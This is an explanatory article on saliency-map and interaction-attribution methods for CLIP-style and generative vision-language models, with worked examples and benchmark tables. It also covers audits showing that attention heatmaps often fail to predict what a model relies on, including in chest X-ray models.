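Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cow on a beach a low score for "a photo of a cow", and a projection places the photo among beach scenes. The plot shows that the photo's embedding resembles those of beach scenes, but not that the sand lowered the score. The score depends only on the photo's vector and the text's, but the dot's position also depends on every other input in the plot. Adding a few hundred unrelated images can therefore move the dot without changing the score. Conversely, the two models in the worked example gave the same pair of cow photos cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, and this difference did not appear in the t-SNE plots. PCA may also omit the direction that determines the score, as in a toy model worked through later.

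Better projections would not solve this, because even the full set of embeddings does not show how the model produced any one of them. The photo is a single point, with the cow, the sand and the sky already combined. Finding out whether the sand matters requires covering it and running the model again. One could then plot the altered photo as a second point to see it move away from the beach scenes, but the change in the score already shows whether the sand matters.

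## How saliency maps trace one output back to pixels and words

Covering the sand and running the model again tests a single region, whereas a saliency map scores every pixel, patch or word. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a number earlier in the model changes. This takes one forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model, and one backward pass, which works back through the layers from the output. Other methods hide different parts of the input and record the output each time, which takes many forward passes but no gradients.

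### Choosing the output

A saliency map depends on which score it explains. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows separate maps for the "cat" and "dog" scores of one photograph containing both animals, and each map covers only the animal named. The same method works for a word in a caption or the answer to a question. Verbs can also change a map. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares one photograph with the words "holding" and "standing". The map for "holding" centers on a person's hands, while the map for "standing" centers on the legs and also marks some sticks standing in the snow behind.

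A map of a similarity and a map of a probability can also differ, even when both are correct. Suppose covering the grass lowers an image's similarity to the cow sentence from 0.30 to 0.25, to the horse sentence from 0.25 to 0.20, and to the sheep sentence from 0.20 to 0.15. A map of the cow similarity gives the grass a score of 0.05. But the softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities, which haven't changed, so the probability of "cow" stays at 99.3% and a map of that probability gives the grass a score of zero.

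In a generative model, the log-probability of a token depends on the image, the question and the part of the answer already generated. In the answer "The cow is standing on a beach", for example, the first six words affect the probability of "beach". A complete saliency map therefore scores all three inputs.

### Pixel gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest gradient map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, scores each pixel by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it. Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026), in *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, use it on five dual encoders. For an image I with cosine similarity s to a text, the score of the pixel at (x, y) is

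saliency(x, y) = max over red, green and blue of |∂s / ∂I(x, y, color)|

The absolute value removes the sign, so a pixel looks equally important whether brightening it would raise or lower the similarity. Ghazanfari and colleagues then blur the map and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The strongest pixel therefore always gets the hottest color, even if no pixel affects the similarity much, so colors can't be compared between maps. All five models' maps covered broad parts of the image, which the researchers took as a sign that the models use many regions to match a long description. Some of that breadth may come from the blur, which turns a single pixel into a spot about 26 pixels wide.

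A gradient also describes only small changes. Suppose a score grows with the amount of grass g but levels off at 1, so that score = min(g, 1), and the photograph has g = 3. Removing a little grass wouldn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, but covering all the grass would lower the score from 1 to 0. Another weakness, which Selvaraju and colleagues point out, is that pixel-level gradient maps for different classes look nearly identical.

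Their own method, Grad-CAM, works on a late layer of a convolutional network, an older kind of image network. Such a layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For an output y and feature maps A_k, Grad-CAM computes

α_k = average over all positions of ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) )

The weight α_k estimates how much feature map k supports the output, and ReLU replaces negative weighted sums with zero. With two feature maps weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a position with activations 2 and 1 scores 0.8, while one with activations 0.2 and 3 scores −0.5, which becomes 0. In the cat-and-dog example, the resulting maps closely resembled occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation.

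Grad-CAM transfers poorly to CLIP models with vision transformers. The image-text similarity uses only the class token from the last layer, so the final patch tokens have no gradient. Zhao and colleagues had to use the previous layer, and the maps marked many points unrelated to the text.

### Attention relevance

In a transformer, the class token collects information from patches through attention, so the attention weights seem a natural starting point. But heads differ in importance, and a high weight doesn't tell whether the information raised or lowered the score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, therefore multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

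Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here A is a head's table of attention weights, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A second table, R, records how relevant each input token is to each current token. It starts as the identity matrix, because at first every token contains only itself, and each layer updates it:

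R ← R + Ā · R

The product accounts for indirect routes through other patches. Suppose patch 7 reads from patch 3 in one layer with Ā = 0.4, and the class token reads from patch 7 in the next with Ā = 0.5. In the class token's row, patch 7 then has a relevance of 0.5 and patch 3 has a relevance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, although the class token never read from patch 3 directly. The class token's row after the last layer is the saliency map.

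If image and text tokens share one sequence, the same rule covers both, and the row contains scores for patches and words. For models that pass information between separate image and text streams, Chefer and colleagues keep additional tables for each direction, all starting at zero.

### Grad-ECLIP

Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's attention is often so concentrated on a few patches that maps built from it become confusing. Their method, Grad-ECLIP, starts from the last attention layer's contribution to the class token. If head divisions are ignored, this is a weighted sum of vectors v_i, one from each token:

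o = Σ_i softmax_i(q · k_i / √C) v_i

The query q comes from the class token, the keys k_i come from the tokens it reads, and C is the length of these vectors. The gradient w = ∂s/∂o estimates how much each coordinate of o matters to the similarity s. The score of patch i is then

H_i = ReLU( λ_i (w · v_i) )

If λ_i were the softmax weight, H_i would equal Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention for that layer, since w · v_i is the gradient with respect to the attention weight. Grad-ECLIP instead sets λ_i by rescaling the products q · k_i to run from 0 to 1. For example, softmax inputs of 10, 8 and 2 give attention weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, but rescaled weights of 1, 0.75 and 0. The second patch therefore counts for much more in the map than in the model.

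Zhao and colleagues also run the last layer with one attention head instead of CLIP's usual several. The maps highlighted more of the surroundings with the original heads. The single-head maps look cleaner, but the real model may have used those surroundings, so the case for these changes rests on the deletion and insertion scores below.

Grad-ECLIP can also score words by applying the same calculation to the end-of-text token. For a picture of a dog and the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", it ranked "dog" and "frisbee" highest. Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer for images but add up the last eight layers for text, because those choices performed best.

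### Occlusion, random masking and the cost of each method

Masking methods actually change the input and measure how the model's output responds. One such method is occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers. For an image divided into 196 patches, it takes 197 forward passes, one for each patch and one for the untouched image. Occlusion can miss regions that duplicate each other, as in the example of the two cows in a meadow.

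Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE, hides many regions at once. It draws random coarse masks, enlarges them to the size of the image, shifts them slightly and records the score under each. Apart from the masks' soft edges, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, the importance of pixel i is a simple average:

importance of i = average score over the masks that leave i visible

Suppose the masks keep half the pixels, and the average score is 0.20 overall and 0.24 when the cow's head is visible. The average must then be 0.16 when the head is hidden, so showing the head raises the score by 0.08 on average. Game theorists call this difference the Banzhaf value. It ranks the pixels in the same order as RISE, provided every pixel is equally likely to be visible.

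The table adds Zhao and colleagues' measurements for CLIP ViT-B/16. They removed or restored 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps and averaged CLIP's accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images. Since the test covers only half the pixels, the numbers aren't comparable with areas under full curves.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
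|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 1 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.383 | 0.249 |
| Pixel gradient | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, partial | 0.011 | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| Attention relevance | 1 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.336 | 0.361 |
| Grad-ECLIP (image) | 1 | 1, partial | 0.017 | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| Occlusion, 196 patches | 197 | 0 | – | – | – |
| RISE | 1 per mask | 0 | 6.238 | – | – |

Grad-ECLIP's advantage is largest in deletion. Its unusual attention weights account for only a little of that advantage, since leaving them out gave 0.254 and 0.372. RISE took almost 400 times as long, so Zhao and colleagues left it out of the accuracy tests. The next section covers independent audits of saliency methods.

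### Maps for words that don't match the picture

A user who asks for "sheep" in a photograph of a horse and a dog often gets a map that highlights the animals anyway. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, trace this to the text embeddings. They compared all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names in an encoder's embedding space and found an average cosine of 0.59 and a minimum of 0.10. No two names were at right angles. If θ is the angle between the embeddings of "dog" and "cat", then

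text("cat") = cos θ · text("dog") + a remainder at right angles to "dog"

Most saliency methods are at least approximately linear in the text embedding, so the map for "cat" contains the map for "dog" scaled by the cosine similarity between the two text embeddings. If that similarity is 0.59, the "cat" map is roughly 0.59 times the "dog" map plus a map for the part of the "cat" embedding that is orthogonal to the "dog" embedding.

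Bilgiç and colleagues measured how well CLIP saliency maps overlapped with the annotated object when the prompt named that object and when it named something absent. Attention relevance scored 48.7 for the correct name and 44.9 for the wrong one, so its maps hardly distinguished the two. Grad-CAM scored 44.7 and 33.8.

Their remedy removes from the prompt's embedding the directions it shares with related concepts, such as similar-looking objects and things often found in the same scenes. This raised Grad-CAM's score for correct names by 6.8 points and made the maps more specific to objects that were present. It barely changed the score for wrong names, and Grad-CAM still produced false maps for them.

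If the dog raises the image's similarity to "cat", then an original map that highlights the dog is faithful to that similarity. The edited embedding defines a different score, which CLIP didn't use when it matched the image. It is better for finding what is specifically catlike in the picture, but worse for explaining why CLIP gave "cat" the score it did.

### Attribution for a whole answer

Each token in a generated answer is a possible target for a saliency map. The target could also be the log-likelihood of the whole answer, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, but this gives "the" the same weight as "mustard". *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) makes a map for each token and combines the maps with unequal weights.

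The token maps extend Chefer and colleagues' method, which accumulates noise in deep language models. GLIMPSE gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradient is positive. It also weights each layer by the size of its gradients and by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Relevance then passes from layer to layer much as before. The map for the whole answer is

answer map = Σ_t β_t · (image map of token t), with β_t = p_t a_t / Σ_k p_k a_k

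Token t has probability p_t and average relevance a_t to the words of the question. In one of Shen's examples, a model asked what was in some dishes correctly mentioned rice but also mentioned noodles that weren't there. If "rice" had p = 0.9 and a = 0.4 and "noodles" had p = 0.3 and a = 0.2 (invented values), their weights p_t × a_t would be 0.36 and 0.06, and "rice" would contribute 86% of a map combining the two. In the real example, "noodles" also received a low weight, and the map for that word alone marked an area with nothing noodle-like in it. The weighting gives a cleaner summary of the answer, but anyone investigating the error needs the separate map for "noodles".

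GLIMPSE takes one forward pass and one backward pass per generated token, so explaining a 50-token answer takes 50 backward passes. Shen tested it on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The table uses the model's log-likelihood for its own answer and shows areas for the first 30% of patches.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Rank correlation with human attention |
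|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 | 0.020 |
| Attention relevance, all layers | 0.896 | 0.194 | −0.153 |
| Attention relevance, last 12 layers | 0.719 | 0.321 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 | 0.250 |
| Human attention | 0.589 | 0.502 | – |

GLIMPSE did best among the automatic methods, but maps of where people looked predicted the model's behavior better still, so GLIMPSE missed some regions that mattered to the output. Shen tested the depth factor, a design choice, by measuring agreement with people. Agreement fell below zero without the factor, but this test measures plausibility. The deletion and insertion results are better evidence for the method.

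### What one score per input loses

All the maps so far give each input a single number. That isn't enough when inputs work together. Suppose a patch and a word each contribute nothing alone but produce a similarity of 0.3 together. A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages what an input adds over every order in which the inputs could appear. The patch adds 0 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so it gets 0.15, and so does the word. The interaction is what the pair produces beyond its separate effects:

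interaction = f(both) − f(patch) − f(word) + f(neither) = 0.3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.3

Very different models can produce the same two scores of 0.15:

| How the inputs combine | Neither | Patch only | Word only | Both | Score of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Independently | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| As substitutes | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.3 |

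Removing the patch lowers the similarity by 0.3, 0.15 or 0, depending on the row, and a reader can't tell which from the scores. In a caption such as "a black dog next to a yellow hydrant", the problem affects every word. A map can highlight the dog, the hydrant and all the words without showing whether the model connected "yellow" with the hydrant or with the dog.

### FIxLIP

To measure these connections, Baniecki and colleagues developed FIxLIP, which treats explanation as a game with the image patches and text tokens as players. For any set M of visible players, the value of the game is the similarity of the masked image and masked text:

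ν(M) = cos(image with only its patches in M, text with only its tokens in M)

FIxLIP approximates this function with a constant, a score for each player and a score for each pair:

ν̂(M) = e₀ + Σ e_i + Σ e_ij, summed over the players and pairs in M

It chooses the scores e that minimize the squared error over all masks, with each mask weighted by how many of the n players it leaves visible:

F_p = Σ_M p^|M| (1 − p)^(n − |M|) · (ν(M) − ν̂(M))²

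Baniecki and colleagues call this measure p-faithfulness, and a smaller value means a closer fit. Each mask is weighted by the probability of drawing it if every player stays visible with probability p. At p = 0.5, all masks count equally. A higher p gives more weight to masks that hide little, which keeps the images closer to the model's training images.

In the toy case of a patch and a word that work only together, the fit is exact, with both single scores at 0 and the pair's score at 0.3. FIxLIP can convert these scores back to an ordinary saliency map by adding p times each input's interaction scores to its single score. The patch then gets 0.15 at p = 0.5, the same as before, but 0.21 at p = 0.7, because the word is visible more often. An input's ordinary score therefore depends partly on how often the method shows the inputs it interacts with.

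Trying every mask is impossible, so FIxLIP samples masks and fits the scores by least-squares regression. Each masked input is one observation. Each player (an image patch or text token) has a column that equals 1 when it is visible, and each pair has a column that equals 1 when both its members are visible. A CLIP ViT-B/16 with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 226 × 225 / 2 = 25,425 pairs, so the fit needs many observations.

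FIxLIP can compute many similarities from few encodings because a dual encoder processes images and texts separately. FIxLIP encodes a set of masked images and a set of masked texts, then compares every image with every text, so a thousand of each gives a million similarities from 2,000 encodings. These similarities are less informative than a million from independent masks because they reuse the same images and texts, but the estimate remains unbiased. Reusing the encodings made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. This doesn't work for generative models that process image and text tokens together.

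Researchers who still want fewer pairs can keep only those that join a patch to a text token, which leaves 196 × 30 = 5,880. They can also keep only the 72 players with the largest single scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This second method can discard a patch that interacts positively with one word and negatively with another, because the two effects may cancel in its single score.

Baniecki and colleagues tested FIxLIP on 1,000 image-caption pairs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. To extend deletion and insertion to pairs, they chose the set of tokens of each size that an explanation predicted would have the highest or lowest similarity, then ran the model on it. FIxLIP did better than Grad-ECLIP, attention relevance and a gradient-based interaction method by Möller and colleagues. It also found tokens whose removal raised the similarity, which the gradient methods missed.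 The other methods' rankings of masked inputs correlated with the model's real ranking at only about 0.5. However, FIxLIP became less faithful as the number of tokens grew.

A second test uses a grid of four ImageNet photographs and a text naming one to four of the objects. An explanation scores well if it links each word positively to the patches showing its object and doesn't link it to the other patches. A random explanation scores 0.25. The results below are for CLIP ViT-B/32, averaged over 500 grids.

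| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention relevance | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values, one per input | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Möller and colleagues' interactions | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The first three methods cannot assign different words to different patches, so their fall toward chance demonstrates the limits of the format. Möller and colleagues' method does best with several objects but did poorly on MS COCO. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the poor result to the method's omission of single effects and of interactions within the image or within the text. A method can evidently link words to the right objects without accurately predicting how the similarity will change.

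Interactions between tokens and image patches can show that a model matched a caption to an image for a bad reason. For a caption about a doll suspended between two parking meters, the strongest interaction was between the token "doll" and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". An ordinary saliency map could have highlighted both without showing the connection between them.

### Lifting existing maps to pairs

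FIxLIP needs up to millions of similarities for one explanation. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, start from an existing saliency method and ask how its score for one input changes when other inputs disappear. For a patch i and a word j, the meta-attribution is

φ(j → i) = Shapley value of word j for the saliency score of patch i

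To compute it, they hide different combinations of words, make a new map each time and average how much word j changes the patch's score. The averages for all the words, plus the patch's score when every word is hidden, add up to its original score. A ten-word text has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, few enough to try them all, and this takes about as much computation as the original map.

Their example is the function f = x₁ + x₁x₂². At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, x₁ alone contributes 1 and its combination with x₂ contributes 4. A simple saliency method that multiplies each input by its gradient gives x₁ a score of 5 and x₂ a score of 8. Meta-attributions split the 5 into 1 for x₁ alone and 4 for the influence of x₂ on it. They attribute the whole 8 to the influence of x₁ on x₂, since x₂ has no effect alone. Meta-attributions can therefore give different scores to the influence of x₁ on x₂ and of x₂ on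 x₁, whereas FIxLIP gives each pair only one number.

The split depends on which saliency map supplied the scores. With Shapley values instead of gradients, x₁ scores 3, x₂ scores 2, and each influence is 2. Meta-attributions therefore explain a saliency method's scores, and any error in those scores carries over.

On grids with four named objects, meta-attributions raised the score of attention relevance from 0.25 to 0.90 for CLIP ViT-B/16, and that of Grad-ECLIP from 0.25 to 0.84. FIxLIP scored 0.79 and Möller and colleagues' method 0.86. The much larger MetaCLIP 2 showed a similar pattern. MaskCLIP's score also rose, from 0.25 to 0.89, even though it is a heatmap of patch-to-text similarity and doesn't measure what the output depends on. A high score on this test therefore shows that a method can tell which word belongs to which object, but not that removing the patch would change the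 output as predicted.

### Properties without a location

Even a perfectly faithful map only assigns importance to parts of an image, and many properties don't belong to a particular part. The maps for "cows" and "three cows" might both highlight the same three animals, without showing whether the model counted them. A caption about an empty street depends on the absence of things such as cars, which can't be located in any one patch. Blur, dusk lighting or a watercolor style affects every patch.

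Color and shape can also occupy the same pixels, so a saliency map may not show which one the model used. Zhao and colleagues inferred from their map of an ordinary banana photograph that CLIP relied mostly on the color yellow. For an uncolored pencil sketch, the map followed the curve, and for a colored drawing, it marked the yellow areas more than the black outlines. The comparison makes their reading plausible, but the two properties still overlap in the photograph. Covering patches of the image can't separate them, but repainting the banana blue while keeping its outline would.

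Saliency maps also don't show the computation between input and output. The interaction between "doll" and the "dollar" patch suggests that CLIP recognized the printed letters, but it doesn't show where in the network that happened or whether the same components recognize text on other signs. Like other masking methods, FIxLIP uses only the model's outputs for masked inputs, so two networks that produced the same similarities for all of those inputs would get the same 25,425 interaction scores, even if their internal computations differed.

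## Testing saliency maps against the model and against people

Researchers test saliency maps in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cow on a beach a low score for "a photo of a cow", and a map marks the sand as the reason. An overlap test compares the map with the labeled outline of the cow, and this map fails. A human agreement test compares the map with the regions people say matter. Most people would probably point to the cow, so the map fails again. A hiding test covers the marked region and runs the model again, and the map passes if covering the sand raises the score.

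Only the hiding test measures faithfulness. Overlap and human agreement measure plausibility, which is useful to someone who wants to find objects in pictures and doesn't care how the model scored them. A map can disagree with people and still show good evidence. In one of Shen's examples, a model correctly answered a question about a sports scene, and the map marked the court's lines and surface, while people had looked at the players.

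In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) measured how closely an image token's overlap with the labeled object tracks its influence on the model. They restored the tokens of a noisy image to their clean state one at a time and recorded how much of the lost image-text similarity came back each time. In CLIP, the correlation between overlap and recovery was only 0.062 over 100 samples. In six larger models, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

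The result probably understates the connection because it relies on intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. In a 14 × 14 grid, a patch that lies completely inside a box covering a tenth of the image has an IoU of only about 0.05. One token presented as an example of an influential token away from the object has an IoU of 0.049, so it could be in the middle of the object.

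### Randomizing the model

A more basic question is whether a map depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and computed the maps again. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't show what the trained network learned. In one network, they randomized the weights in 17 steps, starting from the output, and compared the map at each step with the original.

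Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, hardly changed either. A second experiment used networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for an unrelated label.

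These maps look convincing because they follow the edges in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues show that an edge detector, a simple filter with no trained model, produces strikingly similar images. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values have a related problem. The background of a handwritten digit has pixel value zero, so the product is zero there for every network, and the digit's shape remains visible even when the gradient is random.

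But passing the test proves little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, calls it necessary but not sufficient. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of noise gets an excellent score, because two samples of noise don't resemble each other. They also explain why a good map may change less than expected. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't respond to it, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomization.

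Their occlusion tests reversed part of the ranking. Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect of hiding regions better than several gradient methods whose maps had changed more under randomization. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trace some failures to the choice of task. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, one map had a high cosine similarity (0.963) with its randomized version, even though the ranking of the patches had become negatively correlated with the original and the top tenth of patches overlapped no more than chance would predict. Randomization is therefore useful as a warning when a map stays the same by every measure, but it can't rank methods by faithfulness.

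### Overlap and human rankings in art history

*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) applied an overlap test and a test of human agreement to seven methods for explaining CLIP. The overlap test used two collections of paintings, IconArt and ArtDL, in which people had drawn boxes around figures and objects such as angels, beards and the attributes of saints.

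To turn a map into a box, Schneider kept the pixels above a threshold and drew the tightest box around the largest connected area. The box counted as correct if its IoU with the labeled box was at least 0.3. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half have an IoU of 0.33, so this is a lenient standard. Schneider also gave each method the threshold that worked best for it on the test images.

| Method | CLIP image network | Correct boxes, IconArt | Correct boxes, ArtDL |
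|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | ResNet-50×16 | 28.8% | 52.3% |
| LeGrad | ViT-B/32 | 27.2% | 43.8% |
| ScoreCAM | ResNet-50×16 | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| gScoreCAM | ResNet-50×16 | 23.4% | 38.2% |
| LayerCAM | ResNet-50×16 | 17.8% | 24.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet-50×16 | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50×16 | 13.9% | 26.8% |

LeGrad ran on a vision transformer and the other six methods on a convolutional network, so LeGrad's second place may be due to the network. Only the comparison among the other six isolates the effect of the method. Object size affected the results more than most changes of method did. CLIP Surgery found 66% of the large objects in IconArt but only 9% of those that covered less than 1% of the picture.

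CLIP Surgery, explained in the next section, uses one modified forward pass and no gradients, so it never measures how the score responds to a change in the image. Its first-place ranking shows that it is good at locating things in paintings, but a method can do that without finding what the score depends on.

For the second test, Schneider recruited 33 participants, mostly students with a basic knowledge of art history. They saw seven artworks with two terms each, marked the regions they considered relevant to a term, and then ranked the seven maps by how well they matched those marks. They ranked CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM highest, and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM lowest. This order is close to that of the overlap test, as expected when people mark the same objects that annotators boxed.

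Schneider measures agreement between participants with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was high for concrete things: 0.83 for "flower" in a Monet, 0.71 for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*, and 0.62 for "left foot" in Ingres's *Oedipus and the Sphinx*. It was low for "lustful", and also for "Sphinx". Because W measures only agreement, it can be high even if all seven maps are poor, provided participants agree on which are the least bad.

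Human marks can also be incomplete or wrong. Ingres's painting contains three left feet, one in shadow and one severed at the bottom edge, and most participants seem to have marked only the obvious one. In a Botticelli painting with three similar women around the dead Christ, many participants marked the wrong woman as the Virgin Mary. A saliency map that disagreed with them could be more accurate about the painting, but comparing the map with their marks wouldn't establish what CLIP used.

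### An audit of medical models

The difference between plausible and faithful matters more when a doctor relies on the map. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied overlap tests and hiding tests to models that answer questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. They tested Google's medical model MedGemma-4B in its original form and in versions fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently, one with changes in layers 15 to 19 and another in all 34 layers. They also tested LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, two models for chest X-rays, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet, served as positive controls, cases where the tests should find something.

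The first overlap test used 637 X-rays from the PadChest collection, on which radiologists had drawn boxes. A map that favors the middle of every X-ray will hit many boxes by luck, so the researchers also scored each map against wrong boxes. The original MedGemma's attention map scored lower on the true boxes (0.037) than on boxes shifted to the side (0.042), boxes of random size (0.048) or random boxes far away (0.052).

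The next test used 643 X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the disease pixel by pixel. No map from any of the vision-language models had more than 22% of its total saliency inside the outline. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet had only 20.9% there and still counts as a pass, so a low percentage alone does not mean failure. The classifiers pass because their maps fit the outlines better than shuffled maps do, by a margin that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

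But some of MedGemma's maps also beat shuffled ones. The pointing game measures how often a map's highest point falls inside the outline. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet scored 37.5%, 12.5 points more than when shuffled. A map that multiplies MedGemma's attention by its gradient scored 39.7% for one version of the model, 17.1 points more than when shuffled. Comparing maps with the outlines therefore separates the classifiers from the vision-language models less clearly than Sadanandan and Behzadan's summary suggests.

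Their hiding test is more informative. They divided each X-ray into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches for MedGemma and a coarser grid of 64 for Qwen3-VL. They then filled one patch at a time with gray and recorded how far the model's margin for its answer fell. These effects form an occlusion map, which they compared with the attention map by rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means that attention ranks the patches exactly by their effect, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The last two columns show how much of each map lies inside the radiologist's box.

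| Model | Correlation, PadChest | Correlation, VinDr-CXR | Occlusion map in the box | Attention in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | +0.061 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 tuned | −0.050 | +0.061 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | +0.053 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | – | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | – | 0.005 | 0.066 |

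On PadChest, four of the five correlations are slightly but reliably negative, and changing the fill didn't make them positive. On 300 questions from a second collection, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the change of sign as a further reason not to rely on the maps. The safest reading is that attention in these models is almost unrelated to which patches matter, since only one dataset supports the stronger claim that attention is lower on the important patches.

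Qwen3-VL shows how an overlap test can mislead. The radiologist's box contained 19.8% of its attention, the largest share for any model in the table, but patches in the box accounted for only 3.1% of the effect of hiding patches. A doctor going by the attention maps would have had the most reason to trust Qwen3-VL, even though its answers depended little on the marked area.

LLaVA-RAD is the only model whose attention correlates positively with its occlusion map on PadChest. But that map is nearly empty, and the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

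Other kinds of map did no better. Attention rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients had correlations of about −0.18 to −0.28 with MedGemma's occlusion maps, measured by the size of each patch's effect regardless of direction. Attention rollout multiplies the attention tables of successive layers, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. RISE's correlation was about +0.01, because its random masks barely changed the models' outputs.

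Testing one patch at a time could account for part of this. An enlarged heart extends over many patches, so hiding one leaves most of the evidence in place, and the ranking of the resulting small effects is largely noise. Noise would pull the correlations toward zero, but it wouldn't make them consistently negative. The negative values may arise because models direct much of their attention to "sink" tokens, which the answer doesn't need. The audit also reports no occlusion correlation for the two classifiers, so it doesn't show that a good map would have scored high on this test.

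CheXagent does not expose the attention weights the audit needed, so the researchers covered the whole region the radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, indistinguishable from zero. On VinDr-CXR it was 0.568 with a gray fill and 0.692 with blur. The same model can apparently rely on the annotated region in one dataset and not in another.

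Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that looking at one of these heatmaps is not a reliable way to check whether the model used the right part of the X-ray, and their numbers support this. They don't claim that all explanations of vision-language models fail, that the classifiers are better for patients, or that they tried every method.

### Maps that predict the effect of hiding regions

Results on everyday images are more encouraging. *Saliency-R1* introduced a map that adds up each image token's direct contributions to the score of a generated token, and compared it with six others on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows the paper's deletion and insertion results for 1,000 images from COCO Caption. The scores are likelihoods rescaled so that a blank image scores 0 and the full image scores 100.

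| Map | Deletion, 5% of pixels | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 15% | Insertion, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 78.3 | 2.5 | 28.0 |
| Raw attention | 84.4 | 73.5 | −0.1 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| ATTN-LRP | 76.4 | 52.9 | 12.1 | 45.7 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 73.3 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| *Saliency-R1* | 71.0 | 50.3 | 14.4 | 45.2 |

Removing the 5% of pixels that the *Saliency-R1* map ranks highest lowers the score by 29 points, twice the drop from removing Grad-CAM's top 5%. The *Saliency-R1* map has the best deletion scores in the table, but TAM does better at 15% insertion, and both ATTN-LRP and TAM do at least as well at 30%. ATTN-LRP passes relevance back through the layers by fixed rules, and TAM measures how strongly each image token's state activates a generated word. The researchers had warned that their map might be less faithful than gradient or masking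 methods because it leaves out indirect effects, so the result is better than they had reason to expect.

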